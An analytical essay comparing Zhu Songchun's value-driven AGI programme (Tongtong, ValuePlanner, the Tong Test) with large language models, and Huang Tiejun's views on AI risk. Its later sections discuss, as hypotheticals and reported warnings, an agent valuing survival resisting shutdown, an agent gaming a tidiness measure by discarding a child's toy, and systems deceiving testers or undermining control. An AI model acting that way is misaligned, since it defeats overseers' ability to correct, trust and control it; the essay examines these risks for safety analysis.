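The mathematical results now show only how one early model performed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI has advanced just as far in programming. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a gold-medal performance by AI at the world finals of the main university programming contest.

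OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC sooner. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that the model had solved 75.7 per cent of a set of puzzles within a fixed budget and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles, and o3 took a different version of the test from GPT-4, but the gap between their scores is too large for these differences to explain most of it.

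These results are strong evidence against the paper's statement that a model's output is "confined within the training data". No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude's proof counts as "confined" because it recombines known mathematics, then so does the work of mathematicians, and the word rules out very little. Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so the proof is weaker evidence about whether a model sets its own tasks.

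Models have also improved at everyday reasoning in text. SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. The human baseline, from nine people, is 83.7 per cent. The test's makers used to say that people beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, but they have now crossed out that claim.

Zhu's criticism has held up best on vision. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped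 much less with pictures than with text.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 visual failures from 24 models. Errors about what was plainly visible, such as an object's size or which way it faced, made up 53 per cent. Another 41 per cent concerned things a viewer must infer, such as what had just happened or what someone wanted. Only 5 per cent were failures of logical deduction. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions in seven categories, also shows that models are consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

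This pattern differs from the one Ma and colleagues described, in which models were good with language and bad at reasoning. Today's models reason well once they have the facts, and their mistakes more often come from misreading a picture. That fits Zhu's claim that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. The pattern doesn't show that the gap is permanent, and these tests probably make it look larger than it is in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues, for example, kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once.

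BIGAI has built its own simulator to test such abilities. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its 115 indoor scenes and connected town, where agents can pour, mop, cut food and open doors. The simulator's tasks cover much of what Zhu says large models lack. In one, an agent must plan a route through several rooms to collect paper balls. In another, a group of agents must cooperate to find supplies after a flood while avoiding moving hazards. In a third, a robot must cross a crowd to reach its goal without coming too close to people.

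People completed the clean-up task every time, while BIGAI's agent completed it 60 per cent of the time. The agent got stuck in clutter and had trouble moving between rooms. But this result is not evidence about large models, because the agent was a small program trained by reinforcement learning, and it received only a map of the two metres or so around it. The simulator also uses large models to help control some of its virtual people.

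Sun and colleagues do point out that small early mistakes grow when large models carry out long physical tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its errors, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. An agent that repairs its mistakes can do much better, but it must first be able to see what went wrong.

### Forecasts and definitions

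Zhu restated his position in July 2026 without much change. He told Xiaojing that models had progressed in language, conversation and tool use, but were still essentially different from general intelligence. He also said that a model can be useful in business without being AGI.

Some of this is a forecast about capability, so results can count against it. In his speech that month, Zhu still denied that language models have real reasoning ability. That was already hard to defend, and the Riemann proof four months later made it harder. If "real" reasoning is more than finding and proving new results, Zhu needs to say what it is. He also said that large models hand in a blank exam paper on social intelligence, such as reading intentions and hints. That is an exaggeration, given their scores on SimpleBench, which includes social questions. The results on consistency and vision suggest that his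 forecast that they will struggle to perform reliably in open environments has held up better.

The rest of Zhu's argument follows from his definition. In *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, Xiao (肖, 2026) reports Zhu's view that large models have no motive of their own and cannot answer the question "why should I do this?" A chatbot can easily write a reply, but Zhu means that the reply isn't what makes it act. Exam scores can't refute this because they record what a system did, not why.

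The definition is coherent, but it is less useful for predicting the future than it seems. A machine that proved theorems, ran factories and did most office work on instruction would change the world even though it would not be AGI in Zhu's sense. By 2026 he had added that an AGI's behaviour must align with human values and social norms. Under this definition, a very capable machine that pursued harmful goals of its own would not be an AGI.

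It is also unclear what counts as having values. The 2023 paper allows designers to give an agent a "predefined value system", much as evolution gave animals the drives to survive and reproduce. Developers train preferences into large models too. To exclude those models, Zhu must explain why values designed into an architecture belong to the agent but values trained into a model's parameters do not.

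## What would Zhu build instead, and what does each view imply for risk?

Zhu would build an agent with three parts, which he describes in *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The parts are a cognitive architecture (C), potential functions (U) that represent the agent's skills, and value functions (V) that give it desires and goals. Zhu treats each possible AGI as a point in a space with these three dimensions, so two agents could have identical skills but different goals.

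Zhu sums up the current approach as "large data for small tasks" and his own as "small data for large tasks". A language model is trained on trillions of tokens for one small task, predicting the next token. Zhu wants an agent that can run a household after seeing far fewer examples, and whose values direct what it does and learns.

### How a value produces a task

*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called ValuePlanner that works this way in a simulated home. Several of the researchers are at BIGAI. Zhu is not an author, but the design shows how something like his V could work.

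ValuePlanner receives no instructions. It has seven values, among them bodily wellness, an orderly environment, achievement and stimulation. Each has a fixed weight, and the seven weights together make up the agent's personality. The agent scores a possible task by how much it would change each value, multiplied by that value's weight:

ΔV = w₁Δv₁ + w₂Δv₂ + … + w₇Δv₇.

Suppose the agent is hungry and the room is a mess. The table uses invented numbers and only two of the values. Eating leaves a dirty plate, which makes the room slightly messier, and tidying makes the agent hungrier.

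| Task | Change in wellness | Change in order | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat lunch | +4 | −1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Tidy the room | −1 | +5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

An agent with the first set of weights eats, and an agent with the second tidies. Nobody told either of them to.

The agent states its goal as the result it wants, such as "the cup is in the cupboard". A conventional planning program then searches for actions that produce that result. To put the cup away, the agent must be holding it and standing at an open cupboard, so the program adds the steps that make those things true. If the program proves that no sequence of actions will work, the agent has to revise the goal. The agent also reviews its remaining goals after each success. If it is already at the fridge, for example, it can take out the milk it needs for the next job.

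In ValuePlanner, a large language model chooses the goals by proposing a list, criticising it and revising it. So the part that weighs one value against another is the kind of system that Zhu says has no values and cannot really reason. A defender of Zhu could answer that the weights on the values come from outside the model and that the planner catches many of the model's mistakes. That is a good argument for adding an architecture to a large model, but Zhu says he wants to replace large models as the foundation.

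### Tongtong and the Tong Test

BIGAI's best-known agent is Tongtong, a simulated little girl. Zhu describes how his team enlarged Tongtong's world in remarks to CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Tongtong began in a small room with toys on a table, where it learned to pick up, move and stack them. The team then added a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, and then simulated parents, grandparents and a younger brother. Later it added a kindergarten and a town, where one task was to find out who was responsible for a cat.

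*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, proposes testing such agents in a virtual world. "Tong" is the Chinese character for "general". The paper defines a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where φ_initial is a set of possible starting states and φ_target is a set of acceptable results. For tidying a table, φ_initial contains every arrangement that counts as messy. A program can therefore keep generating new versions of the task, which makes the test hard to pass by memorising answers.

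The most interesting examples test a household robot's judgement. It comes across a crying baby, a situation nobody trained it for. It finds a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilt coffee and must not throw the money out with the rubbish. A small child asks it for sharp scissors, which a perfectly obedient robot would wrongly hand over.

Peng and colleagues arrange values in five levels, from survival needs at the bottom to the good of the group at the top. According to Hannas and colleagues, there is a basic and an advanced level for the self, a basic and an advanced level for social life, and a final level for the group. This order is a moral position. Someone who thinks that individual rights limit what a group may demand would not put the group at the top. One of the theories that Peng and colleagues draw on, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, arranges values in a circle,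 with conflicting values on opposite sides, rather than ranking them.

In the ICLR abstract, Zhu says the test puts Tongtong's intelligence at the level of a three- or four-year-old. A later claim is that some of its abilities match those of a five- or six-year-old. No outside group is known to have tested either claim. BIGAI built the agent and the simulated world, and its researchers helped design the test. Huang's institute also reported its own results for Emu3, but mostly on tests that others had designed.

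The ages would be hard to interpret even if outsiders confirmed them. A child's abilities develop together, so knowing that a child is four tells you roughly what else to expect. You can't infer a machine's other abilities in this way. A pocket calculator does sums better than most adults, but it doesn't have an adult's intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, argues in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that standard environments are useful for trying out unfinished systems, but not for measuring general intelligence precisely, because it isn't a well-defined quantity like temperature.

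Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in the simulator that Sun and colleagues described. They measured how much value the agent gained, how well its behaviour fitted its assigned personality, and how varied its actions were. They report that it behaved coherently over long periods in ways that agents driven by instructions or immediate needs did not. This is evidence that explicit values can organise an agent's behaviour in a simple home, but not that those values are good.

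### Would values make an agent safe?

Zhu argues that people need to trust both an AI's ability and its values, which they must recognise as their own. He considers trust in its values more fundamental, and Hannas and colleagues quote him as saying that "the core of trust between people is value identity".

He concludes from this that values should drive the agent from the start. Developers of large models mostly train a system to predict text and then correct its behaviour. Peng and colleagues point out that no finite set of rules or examples covers everything that can happen in a home. An agent that cares about the baby has some reason to act sensibly in situations the rules don't cover. Zhu even offers his framework as "a solution to AGI safety".

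Peng and colleagues, including Zhu, are more cautious. They say separate systems are essential to regulate the tasks a value-driven agent sets itself and constrain what it does. That is good advice, but it means even Zhu and his collaborators would not rely on the agent's values alone.

Somebody also has to choose the agent's values. Zhang and colleagues started with Schwartz's ten categories and dropped power, tradition and universalism, the last of which includes concern for everyone's welfare. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", which is mostly about looking after the home. These choices were reasonable for a simulated home with nobody else in it, but an agent with these values would have no separate concern for people if someone moved it to a house with a toddler.

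Peng and colleagues want an AGI to follow the values of human society, not those of particular individuals or organisations. But societies disagree about values, so an organisation would still have to decide which ones to install. Hannas and colleagues think Zhu's proposal would also suit the Chinese state. In their reading, China's leaders fear that large models will undermine their rule, and an AI driven by Party values would reinforce "State ideology, potentially forever".

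That is an interpretation of Zhu's programme. In the remarks Hannas and colleagues quote, he talks about the national economy, people's livelihoods and shared values, and doesn't mention the Party. Still, a government could set the values in a value function as easily as a family could. Large models face the same political pressure. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Chinese security requirements for generative AI that treat content violating "core Socialist values" as a main risk.

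A mistake in the values could also be hard to notice. Suppose the designers measure order by counting the objects left lying around. The agent could then raise its score by throwing away a child's half-finished model aeroplane, and evaluators who also counted objects would record this as a success. To notice the mistake, someone would have to check what the agent had thrown away. Checking whether the behaviour fitted the agent's personality wouldn't help, because this agent does value order.

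Explicit values have an advantage here, because an engineer who finds the aeroplane can look up the weight given to order, reduce it and see what changes. This is much harder when preferences are spread across billions of parameters. But a language model determines what "stewardship" means in a particular room, so part of ValuePlanner's value system is still inside a large model.

Zhu's plan also raises the question of whether it is wise to build an agent that sets its own goals. Unlike a machine that can stop once it has followed its instructions, an agent driven by values always has more to do. The lowest of its five value levels concerns survival. Wasil and Durgin quote US Senate testimony in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned about goals that include or imply an AI's "maintenance of its own agency", which he considered equivalent to a survival objective. An agent that values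 its own survival has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Its higher values might outweigh that reason, but only if the designers specified them correctly.

At the same level of ability, then, the self-directed agent is probably more dangerous. But an obedient machine will help anyone who gives it orders, including a criminal, while a machine with good values might refuse. Tongtong itself poses little threat because it has a small child's abilities at best and runs in a simulation.

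### Can large models acquire values?

Zhu's safety argument is less persuasive if developers can train good values into large models. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues doubted that this was possible. They argued that a language model has no explicit "moral engine" and that "good" and "bad" are only words for it to predict. Developers can correct answers they dislike, but nothing guarantees that the corrections will carry over to new questions.

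They cite an experiment in which researchers put the same ethical dilemmas to different models in different languages. Decisions differed widely between models, and even a single model's decisions changed with the language. Someone with a firm view about a dilemma should hold it in any language, so this is good evidence that the models of the time lacked stable values. It doesn't show that better training couldn't produce them.

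Peng and colleagues, who are on Zhu's side, say that an agent's values can be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and that it could acquire implicit values by learning from people's preferences or through reinforcement learning designed for safety. Developers of large models use similar methods. If these methods can give Zhu's agent values, it is hard to see why they couldn't give a large model values too.

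The remaining difference is that the values in Zhu's agent are supposed to produce its tasks, while those in a chatbot mostly shape its answers to other people's requests. This matters less for safety than for Zhu's definition of AGI. A chatbot that reliably refused to help a criminal would be safer than one that didn't, even if it never set itself a task.

There is no known test of whether an agent built on Zhu's plan would be more consistent. ValuePlanner has never had to choose between its own comfort and avoiding harm to a stranger, because the home it operates in has no strangers.

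### Huang on risk

Huang has written about the dangers of advanced AI for longer than most people in the field. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter survey, traces his views to a 2015 article about a machine "superbrain". There he saw no fundamental barrier to building one and was hopeful about the result, but wrote that it remained to be seen "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

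By 2021 Huang was worried about why such a machine might go wrong. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. Huang and his co-authors recommended making models interpretable, strictly limiting an AGI's basic values and giving it human ones. Their advice on values is close to what Zhu says now.

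Logogram reports that Huang signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published about a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and said nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" what developers were building.

In March 2024 he also signed a statement from the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS held four meetings between 2023 and 2025, but lists Huang as a signatory only for the Beijing one and doesn't list Zhu at all. The Beijing statement proposed prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Wasil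 and Durgin quote its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

Huang has since put more emphasis on defence. According to Logogram, he said in 2025 that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He has called for investing as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubts that this will happen. Logogram observes that BAAI itself has not produced much research on AI safety.

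These worries do not strictly contradict the aeroplane analogy, by which Huang argues that builders need not wait for a theory. One can think both that people are able to build a general intelligence without understanding it and that doing so is dangerous. The first belief makes the second more urgent, because it means that ignorance cannot be relied on to slow everybody down.

There is still a tension in his position. The 2021 paper listed uninterpretable models first among the dangers, and the pause letter objected to building systems that nobody understands. In 2026 he dismissed people who won't call a system intelligent until it can be explained. He may have changed his mind about how much understanding safety requires, or he may expect the shields to work without that understanding.

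The history of aviation offers little reassurance either. In 1908 Orville Wright crashed during a demonstration flight, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died. The brothers found the cause, and aeroplanes became safer because people survived to learn from such accidents. If an AI caused an existential catastrophe of the kind mentioned in the Beijing statement, nobody could correct the design afterwards.

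### What follows if either man is right

If Huang is right, general systems will arrive before anyone can explain how they work. Developers would then have to judge them mainly by testing their behaviour, and limit the damage they can do if the tests miss something. Such tests may not be enough, because a system that deceives its testers can pass them. A statement from the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 warned that some AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

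If Zhu is right, the immediate dangers of today's models are that people will trust them with work they can't do reliably and that investors who overvalue them will lose a great deal of money. The harder problem will come later, from agents with their own goals, which Zhu and others are trying to build.

Even if Zhu is right, large models can do serious damage in the meantime, because a system with no motives of its own can still carry out a criminal's instructions or misunderstand an innocent person's.

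ValuePlanner also suggests that the two sets of risks may not stay separate. It already combines a large language model with values that generate tasks. If someone replaced that model with a much more capable one and connected the agent to the real world, the agent would set its own goals, as Zhu wants, but by a process that nobody can fully explain.
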